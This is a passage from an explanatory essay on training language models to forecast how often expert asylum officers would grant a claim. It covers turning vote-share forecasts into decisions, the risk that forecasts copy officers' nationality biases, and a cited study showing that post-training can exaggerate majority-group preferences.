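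Having two officers independently decide the same file would distinguish the two offices, because the officers would always agree in the first but only 52% of the time in the second (0.6² + 0.4²). A developer needs two decisions on a random sample of files, not on every file, before reading the model's forecasts as vote shares.

### From a forecast to a decision

Someone still has to decide Alder and Birch's claim after a model correctly predicts that 60% of officers would grant it. A model trained with RLCR would answer "grant", because the majority's answer is most likely to match an officer's. A developer who prefers another way of combining votes, such as one that protects the worst-off group, has to apply it separately.

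The vote share can also differ from the probability that the claim is sound. Suppose an agency considers it three times as bad to return someone to danger as to admit someone who was never at risk. It should then grant asylum whenever the chance of danger is above 25%. A forecast that 40% of officers would grant doesn't establish whether the chance of danger is above that threshold. If every officer thought the danger 45% likely and refused all claims below 50%, the correct forecast of grants would be zero, even though the claim meets the agency's threshold. In such cases, the developer should ask officers for their estimates of the danger as well as their decisions.

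A forecast can still be useful before the decision. An agency could send claims with a predicted split to a panel, or tell an officer that colleagues would probably disagree. Xu and Jurgens describe modeling disagreement as itself a choice about values, since it involves trade-offs between fairness, cost and ease of interpretation. This is clearest when a forecast affects whose claim gets further review.

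### Copying the experts' biases

The most accurate forecast reflects everything that influences the experts, including factors that should not influence them. Suppose officers grant 60% of claims from one country and 40% of equally strong claims from another. The Brier reward is highest when the model forecasts 60% for the first country and 40% for the second. If half the claims come from each country, a model that ignores nationality does best by forecasting 50% for every claim, which raises its average squared error from 0.24 to 0.25.

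The difference is small, so a developer could require the same forecast whichever country is named and lose little accuracy. The forecast would no longer be a best estimate of what these officers would do, but it might be a better starting point for advising them. The biased forecast is more useful for an audit, because changing only the nationality in a file and comparing the forecasts could reveal a bias that is hard to see in real decisions, where no two claims are identical.

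Training can also exaggerate an imbalance. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), Liu, Xu and colleagues trained models on survey answers typical of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, mixed in 11 different proportions. On questions covered in training, the models sided with the larger group at a higher rate than its share of the data when they answered directly. When they reasoned first, their answers followed the proportions much more closely. This is a point in favour of reasoning, but the researchers represented each group by its majority answer, so the experiment can't show whether the models learned the disagreements within a group.

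Exaggerated leanings were sometimes hard to undo. Further supervised training on a balanced mixture restored the balance, but training on comparisons between answers changed the models little. For some models, no mixture restored the balance when the last stage was GRPO. Smaller models that learned from the skewed ones picked up their leanings, even when the training material contained no explicit opinion questions. A developer whose panel has too many officers from one agency should therefore correct the proportions before training, because a later correction may fail and other models may already have learned from the skewed one.
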